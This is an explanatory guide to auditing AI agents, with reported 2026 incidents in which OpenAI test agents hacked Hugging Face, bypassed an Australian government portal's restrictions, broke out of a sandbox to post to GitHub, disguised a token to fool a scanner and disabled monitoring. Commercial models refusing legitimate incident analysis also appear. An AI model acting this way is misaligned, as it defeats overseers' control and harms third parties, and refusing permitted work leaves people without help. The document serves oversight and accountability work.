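The agent stayed within its permissions throughout. The supervisor answers for raising the threshold and forgetting about it, and the finance director, as owner of the claim, answers for a payment system in which one tired person could switch off the approval step. The retailer can fix the system cheaply by giving each supervisor a separate account, making temporary changes expire automatically, and keeping a signed list of who may change what. It also has to look for every other refund between 200 and 500 euros that the agent paid before someone restored the limit, because there are probably others.

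Slow tracing also makes more work for staff. The retailer decided in advance that the payment system would block the agent's large refunds until the owner found the cause of a breach. At 20 large refunds a day, a two-day search means staff handle about 40 without the agent.

Naming someone for all 10 large refunds would be encouraging but not conclusive, because up to 26% of large refunds could still have no traceable authoriser. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 successes in a row. The retailer should report the slowest time as well as the average, since a breach is more likely to resemble the slowest case.

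### Breaches that outsiders find

An auditor's check uncovered the 480-euro refund. Many breaches surface because someone outside notices the effects, such as a customer who complains, another company that finds an intruder, or a researcher who comes across something odd. Others surface because staff talk to a regulator or a journalist. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

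Each of these reports reveals two possible failures, the breach itself and the company's failure to find it first. The company can measure the second. Suppose that 30 customers of the invented retailer complain in one quarter about refusals that turn out to be wrong. The retailer looks up each case and finds that its monitors and graders had flagged 12 of them before the customer complained. If the checks caught 90% of wrongful refusals, they should have flagged about 27.

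The 40% isn't a fair estimate of the catch rate, because staff may have corrected other flagged cases before those customers had reason to complain. Complaints also rarely reveal overpayments, since few people report a refund they weren't owed. But the gap is large enough that the retailer should stop quoting 90% until someone explains it.

The comparison works only if people can report problems easily and the reports reach someone other than the claim's owner. A company may record no complaints because its agent is good or because nobody reads its contact form.

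### Two incidents, from detection to notice

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) make it possible to follow who knew what, and when:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| **11 July** | The attack begins. It lasts about two and a half days |
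| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and stopped an intrusion by AI agents. It has told the police but doesn't know whose model was behind it |
| **17 July** | OpenAI, which is a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| **19 July** | An OpenAI security tool raises an alert about unusual activity in one of its own tests. Nobody connects it with Hugging Face |
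| **20 July** | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face. The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| **21 July** | OpenAI tells the public |

(The date of OpenAI's first contact is uncertain. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on 16 July.)

OpenAI gave notice quickly once it knew, but the alert on 19 July came eight days after the attack began. By then the victim had already detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account of it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that the agents operated on the open internet for days before anybody intervened.

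Attributing the breach depended on comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. This is like matching the retailer's traces to its payment ledger, except that the second set of records belonged to the victim.

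A less capable victim might not have had such records ready. Hugging Face used an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first had refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one.

OpenAI took longer to stop the models completely than to identify them. Even a company that builds AI models can have trouble listing everywhere one is running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but they later found another version in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

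The other incident began earlier, on 18 June 2026, but came to light later. An OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened files that weren't public. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the incident began. The press reported it on 23 September.

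The 84 days could mean that OpenAI was slow to notice, slow to tell the agency, or both. To tell which, a checker needs the date when anyone at the company or any of its monitors first flagged the agent's activity. The invented retailer should promise to tell affected customers within a set time after discovery, and separately publish how long discovery took.

### What the outside investigators had time for

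OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents had done, according to its 29 July update (OpenAI, 2026). It also invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days in total and reported the results in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had initially given them two days, according to Mother Jones.

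The three investigators had six days on site, and the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. To read everything in that time, each investigator would have had to get through about eight items a minute, eight hours a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

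Using AI for this work was reasonable because most of the material would otherwise have gone unread. But findings that a person traced back to particular messages deserve more trust than general statements about what most of the agents were doing. Future investigators could measure the problem by asking their analysis agents about a few hundred messages that people have already read.

The investigation was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. That is reassuring about the seven days they examined, but they couldn't establish whether OpenAI had missed warning signs in June.

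METR has since said that a full investigation would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could supply the basic facts sooner. The August report fits METR's description of a first investigation and should not be treated as a full one.

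### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Researchers are trying to automate part of this work. Suppose the invented retailer splits its refund agent into three agents. The first finds the order, the second applies the policy, and the third pays. A customer receives the wrong amount. The third agent made the payment and the second did the arithmetic correctly, but the first had picked another customer's order.

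In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call the search for this kind of mistake *failure attribution*. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people marked the agent at fault and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. Language models then tried to find that step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the log and keeping the half judged to contain the error.

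The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. For the exact step, the best result was 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked better for finding the step.

Later methods test corrections instead of just reading the log. *AgenTracer* (2025) replayed failed runs with one step corrected, and planted faults in successful runs, to train a small model for the task on examples with known answers. That model beat much larger general-purpose ones. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a language model propose a correction and predict whether it would have saved the task. This method found the right step in just under half of the easier cases and less than a third of the harder ones. Today's models would probably do better on the same logs.

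A deployer can use such a tool to decide where to look first, then confirm the suspicion with an experiment. The retailer reruns the case 20 times in a copy of the system that can't issue payments, with the right order entered by hand. If the wrong amount no longer appears, the first agent was at fault.

Some causes of a breach don't appear in the log. The test that OpenAI's agents were taking contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board. Harder tasks and longer working times also made agents more likely to join the attack. Part of the cause therefore lay in the design of the test, which people had settled before any agent started. A tool that searches for the faulty step would identify an agent, but the people who need to answer for the breach are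 those who chose the tasks and the limits.

### Duties to report, and protection for people who speak up

Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but they cover fewer cases than the word "incident" suggests:

| Who must report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems, under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights | Generally 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
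| Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, under Article 55 | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" |
| Developers of frontier models, under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

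An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not fall under California's loss-of-control category. The fixed deadlines also give a company no reason to look harder for incidents, because they run from the moment it becomes aware of one. Under a 15-day rule, a notice on 10 September in the Australian case would have been on time if OpenAI had discovered the access on or after 26 August.

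Reuters reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promises to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". When an incident becomes public some other way, outsiders can check this promise by asking when OpenAI learned of the incident and whether it had published anything about it.

None of the duties in the table covers the invented refund agent, but data protection law may. If the agent sends one customer's address and order history to another, the retailer generally has 72 hours after learning of the mistake to tell the data protection authority, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

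Employees often know about a problem long before any deadline starts. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower protections have covered people who report infringements of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. California's act prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act, and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But it mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices that a monitor is off might have to rely on more general laws.

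A supervisor who reveals that the invented retailer's staff approve refunds without reading them may have no protection under either law, because the retailer would be breaking a promise rather than violating the AI Act. The retailer can protect her itself by stating in its staff rules that nobody will suffer for reporting a broken claim, inside the company or to its auditor. To test the reporting channel, a checker can send an anonymous report of an invented fault and time how long someone with the power to act on it takes to reply. The checker should also read the confidentiality clauses in staff contracts, since an employee who thinks she has signed away her right to speak won't use any channel.

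### California's suit against OpenAI

A company can also be sued over a broken assurance. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, but that its practice was different. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents had escaped their test environment.

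The first of two legal claims is that misleading statements and unauthorised access to other people's systems broke California's Unfair Competition Law. The second is that unsafe development and testing created a *public nuisance*, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

The two sides also describe the attack differently. OpenAI called it evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI and says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Both descriptions can be accurate, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI decided which safeguards to remove and how closely to watch the agents.

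By OpenAI's own count, which Bonta cites in the complaint, the company lost control of agents on more than 80 occasions while testing them. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as a loss of control and how many tests it ran. The state says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

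OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem all the major AI labs have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

Other laboratories do have the same difficulty, and some of them are also being sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which it filed with three other organisations on 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. But a shared difficulty doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI described its oversight as better than it was, because a company that found constant oversight impossible could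 have avoided promising it.

The stronger argument for OpenAI is about incentives, because some of the state's evidence comes from the company's own disclosures. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI revealed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If disclosure mainly leads to lawsuits, the next company may count its incidents less carefully. That is a good reason to make reporting compulsory, so that the consequences don't fall only on the companies that disclose the most.

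California wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for each person who read a misleading statement. The evidence may matter more than the money, because the state can ask a judge to compel OpenAI to hand over documents, whereas METR and Redwood could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

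The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on either claim yet. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta was still announcing the filing in his weekly newsletter on 22 November.

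## Checking again when an agent's scope grows

After a year, the invented retailer gives its refund agent more to do, because the latest sample suggests that 1% of the agent's decisions break the refund policy, half the rate the retailer allows. The agent will handle furniture as well as smaller goods. It may send an order to a different address, where before it could only correct misspellings in the address. Refunds will need staff approval only above 1,000 euros, up from 200.

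An agent's *scope* is the tasks, tools, data and amounts its deployer lets it handle, and how independently it may act. All of the retailer's evidence comes from the old scope. Suppose requests stay at 10,000 a month and the error rate stays at 1%, so the agent still makes 100 wrong decisions a month. The sum at stake in those decisions has risen from 6,000 to 24,000 euros a month, because the average refund has risen from 60 to 240 euros. The reliability claim would still pass, since it limits only the share of wrong decisions.

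Even 24,000 euros may be too low, because it assumes that mistakes are equally common at every price. Suppose that 2,000 of the requests now concern furniture, at an average of 960 euros, and the other 8,000 still average 60. If the agent gets 3% of the furniture cases wrong and 0.5% of the others, the overall error rate is still 1%, but the sum at stake is

60 × 960 + 40 × 60 = 60,000 euros.

The retailer therefore needs a separate error rate for furniture and a limit in euros as well as in percent.

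### Three ways for scope to grow

The retailer's managers chose to widen the agent's scope. This is the easiest kind of growth to check because it is clear when the change was made and who made it. Sometimes the supplier makes the decision. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. In this mode a monitor replaces most permission requests, so customers on those plans now have to change a setting if they want to approve each action themselves.

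An agent's scope also grows when people grant new permissions without withdrawing old ones. The invented agent might be allowed to issue vouchers for a Christmas promotion and still have that permission in March. Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that an agent in this position "just gradually ends up doing far more than anyone originally signed off on". He thinks people miss this because it never looks like an incident.

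The third way is that a more capable model can do more with the access its predecessor had, which is hard to see in any list of permissions. OpenAI met this problem with the long-running internal model whose use it paused in 2026. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with instructions to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the contest's rules, which were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had stopped at the barrier meant to block outside access, but this one searched for an hour, found a weakness in the barrier and published its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

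Nobody had given that model a new permission. Zhu and Cai observe that people use "more agentic" for at least four different changes: a stronger model, richer software around it, a longer task and a more consequential environment. Each can happen without the others, so a record of scope should have an entry for each. For the refund agent, one dated page could list the model and prompt versions, every tool and exactly what it can do, the kinds of goods and customers covered, the refund amounts, the approvals required, and how long the agent works before anyone checks on it.

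### How much freedom people give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how scope can grow through habit. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

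The longest turns grew too, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January, though that threshold later fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of it, and suggests that users also came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work.

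Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. That is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and stopping an agent because it is slow isn't oversight. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more permissive from the start.

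A different concern is that an agent can gain independence without anyone recording a decision to grant it, as data from Anthropic's other customers show. People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Claude classified each action in isolation and couldn't see any checks that customers carried out later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the study can't show how a retailer's supervisors would behave.

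Surveys of companies suggest that agents often exceed their scope. In 2026 Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to TechInformed, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. That figure combines 29% who reported a measurable impact and 36% who reported a near miss. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gives the 29% as a share of the affected companies, but the two figures add up to 65% only if both are shares of all respondents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports them.

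Some 94% of the same leaders were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 33% said new agents got just the access their task required. Another 38% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically.

Cequence Security, which sells products for controlling agents, commissioned the survey and benefits from alarming results. Its press release, *New Cequence & EMA Research*, states that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of agent pilots. TechInformed's account shows that the 31% is the share of respondents who said most of their unfinished pilots were paused or abandoned. The survey report also attributes the 65% to permissions that grow beyond what agents need. Supporting that claim would require comparing companies that restrict access with companies that don't.

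In *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by another vendor, Zenity, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. Both surveys count a company with one trivial incident the same as a company with an incident every week, so a deployer can't use them to estimate how often its own agent will overstep.

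### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

A deployer can find much of its own excess access in an afternoon. It exports the agent's permissions from the systems that enforce them, because the design document may be out of date, and counts how often the agent used each one. Before the expansion, the invented retailer might find this:

| Permission in force | Original reason | Uses in 90 days | Decision |
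|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Every refund | 31,400 | Keep |
| Pay up to 200 euros without approval | Small refunds | 25,050 | Keep |
| Edit any field in an order record | Correcting misspelt addresses | 412, all in the address field | Limit to the address field |
| Issue vouchers of up to 50 euros | Christmas promotion | 0 | Withdraw |
| Read customers' full purchase history | A fraud trial last spring | 0 | Withdraw |
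| Cancel all open orders for a product | Safety recalls | 0 | Keep, but require an approval |

Limiting the agent to the address field would also have stopped it from changing the delivery date in the earlier example.

Interpreting the counts takes some judgement. The agent hasn't used its recall permission in 90 days because there hasn't been a recall, but it may still need it. Frequent use doesn't show that a permission is appropriate either, since the agent may be using it for something nobody intended. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be risky together, since an agent that can change an address and order a replacement can send a free sofa to a stranger.

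A list of permissions describes what the agent should be able to do. To find out what it can actually do, a checker has to try the forbidden actions. For example, the checker can have a copy of the agent request 201 euros without an approval and confirm that a copy of the payment system rejects the request.

### What should trigger a new check

The retailer should decide which kinds of change require a new check before anyone wants to make a change, because a manager who needs the furniture backlog cleared by Christmas will probably think that adding furniture is a small one.

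| Change | Minimum new check |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or wider powers in an old one | Stage some misuse of the tool and see whether the monitor catches it; try to reverse each new action |
| A higher limit or fewer approvals | Recalculate the sum at stake; grade a sample of the decisions that people no longer approve |
| New goods, customers, languages or channels | Grade a separate sample; repeat the test purchases |
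| A new model or prompt | Rerun past cases and forbidden actions; grade fresh decisions |
| Longer work without supervision | Test runs at least as long as the real ones |
| Much higher volume | Check that staff still have time to review cases and answer alarms |
| Six months without a full check | Compare permissions again, and repeat any test that smaller changes have affected |

The table includes a row on longer work because OpenAI's existing tests, which suited models that worked for shorter periods, missed the failures that appeared when a model could keep trying.

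Small changes can add up without any of them triggering a check. If the retailer rechecks only when a limit rises by more than 25%, five rises of 20% would take the limit from 200 to almost 500 euros without a check. The retailer should therefore compare each proposal with the scope at the last full check rather than with last month's scope.

The agent's own behaviour can also trigger a new check. Arora argues that when an agent is refused access and then tries another route, as OpenAI's agent did on the Australian government portal, the system should treat this as a warning sign. If the refund agent is refused a payment and then makes two smaller ones on the same order, someone should review again what the agent can do.

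### Which evidence still stands

The retailer doesn't have to start again from nothing. It can go through its evidence and ask whether each result depended on something that has changed:

| Earlier result | After the expansion |
|---|---|
| Web and email customers get the AI notice | Stands, if furniture customers use the same channels |
| 1% of decisions break the policy | Needs a quick recheck for smaller goods, because the prompt has changed; no evidence yet for furniture |
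| Staff approve every refund above 200 euros | No longer true; the retailer has to withdraw the promise publicly |
| Reviewers catch 65% of planted errors | Lapsed, because reviewers now see different goods, amounts and mistakes |
| The monitor catches 90% of unauthorised actions | Unknown for address changes; its written list of the agent's powers is out of date |
| Payments match the ledger | The method still works for payments; address changes need matching with the courier's records |
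| Supervisors can halt the agent within five minutes | Stands for payments; untested for a van already on its way to the wrong address |
| An outside auditor's favourable opinion | Covers only the old scope |

The effect of the new approval threshold is easy to underestimate. Suppose that 700 of the furniture requests are above 1,000 euros, and that the other 1,300 and the 600 requests supervisors used to approve are between 200 and 1,000. Each month, the agent will now decide 1,900 requests above 200 euros on its own, where previously it decided none. Supervisors may still feel that they have more control, because they will approve 700 requests a month, 100 more than before.

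Address changes need their own claim. Sending a sofa to the wrong person isn't a refund decision, so neither the error rate nor the sum at stake includes it. The retailer could promise that the agent will change an address only after the customer confirms the change through contact details already on the account. It then has to name an owner for this promise, and the head of customer service may be the wrong choice if the warehouse controls deliveries.

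### Widening in steps, and going back

If the retailer makes all three changes on the same day and complaints double, it won't know which change to reverse. It could instead introduce them one at a time:

1. For a month, staff decide the furniture cases while the agent only proposes decisions, which they don't see until they have made their own.
2. The agent pays furniture refunds of up to 500 euros without approval.
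3. The limit for furniture rises to 1,000 euros.
4. The limit for other goods rises to 1,000 euros.
5. The agent may change addresses, at first only for orders still in the warehouse.

The agent moves on only if it meets a condition that the retailer set beforehand, such as at most two breaches in 313 randomly chosen furniture cases. A limit on the sum at stake can require far more evidence. To bring that sum back to 6,000 euros a month, the error rate would have to fall to 0.25%, and showing that would take about 1,200 cases without a breach. The retailer may reasonably accept a larger sum, but it should say so.

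It also has to decide when the agent loses its new powers. If more than 2% of furniture decisions in a month break the policy, the agent could go back one step. If the agent sends an order to someone not entitled to it, it could lose the power to change addresses until the owner finds the cause. Each new permission could also expire after six months unless the owner renews it, so that forgotten permissions don't stay in place.

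The retailer has to be able to narrow the agent's scope again in practice. If the agent stops handling furniture, people have to decide 2,000 cases a month. At ten minutes each, that is about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. A retailer that has already let go of the staff who did this work will find a reason to keep the agent running, even if the retailer's own rules require it to stop.

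OpenAI's pause is an example of suspending an agent's access and later restoring some of it. Besides the GitHub incident, OpenAI had seen the model split an access token in two and disguise the pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. After suspending access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs and trained this one to do better. It also added the monitor described earlier and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. Then it restored limited access.

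Several parts of this are worth copying, especially using real incidents as tests. Developers should keep some of those incidents out of training, or the model may learn to pass the tests without improving elsewhere. OpenAI's account gives no threshold for restoring access or pausing it again, so outsiders can't tell whether the model met a standard or the company just felt ready.

OpenAI also judged that the misaligned actions its new safeguards missed were low in severity. In one case, the model explored other machines running under its user's name and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines, with no good reason to do so. No harm resulted, but a checker could fairly call that a serious breach of scope.

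A later restoration looks more cautious. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how OpenAI tightened security in August 2026. The company brought back a more limited way of running code, assessed each workload before letting it resume, and reduced standing privileges. Many workloads stayed paused until OpenAI moved them to safer environments.

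### Two legal models

Regulators also have to decide which changes need a new check, and the EU and the United States have chosen different approaches.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change, made once the system is on the market or in use, that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change can take on the provider's duties described earlier.

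The word "substantial" leaves much room for interpretation. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on it. Separate draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Moving from coats to sofas wouldn't make the invented agent high-risk. But if the retailer let it decide who may pay for a sofa in instalments, it could be judging people's creditworthiness, which the Act treats as high-risk.

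The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device describe the specific changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them with pass marks set in advance, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise a later edition, which includes a flowchart and examples.

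| | EU: substantial modification | FDA: plan approved in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **When the question arises** | With each change | Before the first change |
| **Who answers it first** | The company making the change | The FDA |
| **Which changes it suits** | Any, including surprises | Only those the plan describes |
| **What happens outside the limits** | A new assessment | Significant changes probably need a new submission; departing from the plan can bring seizure of the device or an injunction |
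| **Main weakness** | Companies can argue that a change isn't substantial | Nobody can plan for a change they don't foresee |

The two approaches overlap because the AI Act also exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider described those changes in its original assessment.

Two rules in the U.S. Code would be useful well beyond medicine. First, a device must be safe and effective without any of its planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a poor device approved by promising to improve it. Second, when a new device reaches the market because it is similar to an existing one, it must be compared with the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan. This stops a series of small changes from becoming the new standard without a review. The FDA's guidance allows comparison with the changed version once the agency has cleared it separately.

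The retailer can borrow the American method for changes it controls. Its plan would describe the rise from 500 to 1,000 euros, set the sample and the pass mark, and estimate how much money is at risk. It can't describe next spring's model this way because it doesn't know what the provider will change. It can still decide in advance which tests any new model must pass, and use the European question for everything else.

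### Does a good record at small tasks count?

If an agent has made good decisions about coats for a year, that is some evidence that it will make good decisions about sofas. Both tasks require it to find the order, read the dates and apply a deadline, and the retailer has learned that its logs and stop button work. Employers give new staff more responsibility for similar reasons.

The evidence gets weaker as the tasks become less similar. Furniture has its own rules about assembly, collection and transport damage, which the agent has never applied. A refund of 950 euros without human approval is also much more attractive to a fraudster than one of 190 euros, so a year with few fraud attempts at the lower limit is a poor guide to how many there will be at the higher one.

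An agent is also more likely to make a mistake on a longer task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes a 10-step task without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. The 37% could be too high, since OpenAI found that its models followed instructions less reliably as runs got longer.

Anthropic argues for moving faster because existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. In the company's internal use, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even very long turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

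Anthropic says that the last two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures how long a person would need and the other how long the agent ran. Zhu and Cai add that METR's measure requires success only half the time, on fairly clean tasks, and doesn't show how long an agent can safely work unattended. They propose widening an agent's scope only where there is evidence that its authority has limits and that people can detect failures, recover from them and stay in control. They call this a rule of thumb and don't claim to have proved it.

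The rule is sensible because a record of success mostly shows competence, which is a reason to try the next step but not to skip one. The refund agent could decide 10,000 coat refunds correctly, and the retailer still wouldn't know whether anyone would notice a sofa going to the wrong house.

### Keeping up with new models

Each step takes time, and the provider may replace the model before the retailer has finished. Suppose a new model arrives every two months. The retailer waits 60 days to learn which customers were dishonest, so by the time it knows how well a model handled fraud, it is using another one. Asking the provider to keep the old version available helps for a while, but the retailer will eventually have to switch to a newer one.

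A shorter check can cover part of the gap. Within a week, the retailer could regrade 313 decisions, test the monitor on 50 staged incidents and try the forbidden payments. Until the new model passes, the agent could again need approval above 200 euros. That would mean about 600 approvals in the week, or 50 hours of supervisors' time.

The retailer can reduce this work by making as few claims as possible depend on the model. A notice displayed by the website and a payment limit in the payment system's code don't need a full recheck when the model changes. But OpenAI's sandbox was also outside the model, and a more persistent model got through it. The retailer should therefore make a serious attempt to break the limits with each new model, even if the limits haven't changed.

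This arrangement works only if each check is much shorter than the interval between updates. If a check takes one week and the agent is updated every two months, it spends about 12% of its time at the narrower scope. If it is updated every two weeks, it spends half its time there, and the retailer would do better to leave the limit at 200 euros.
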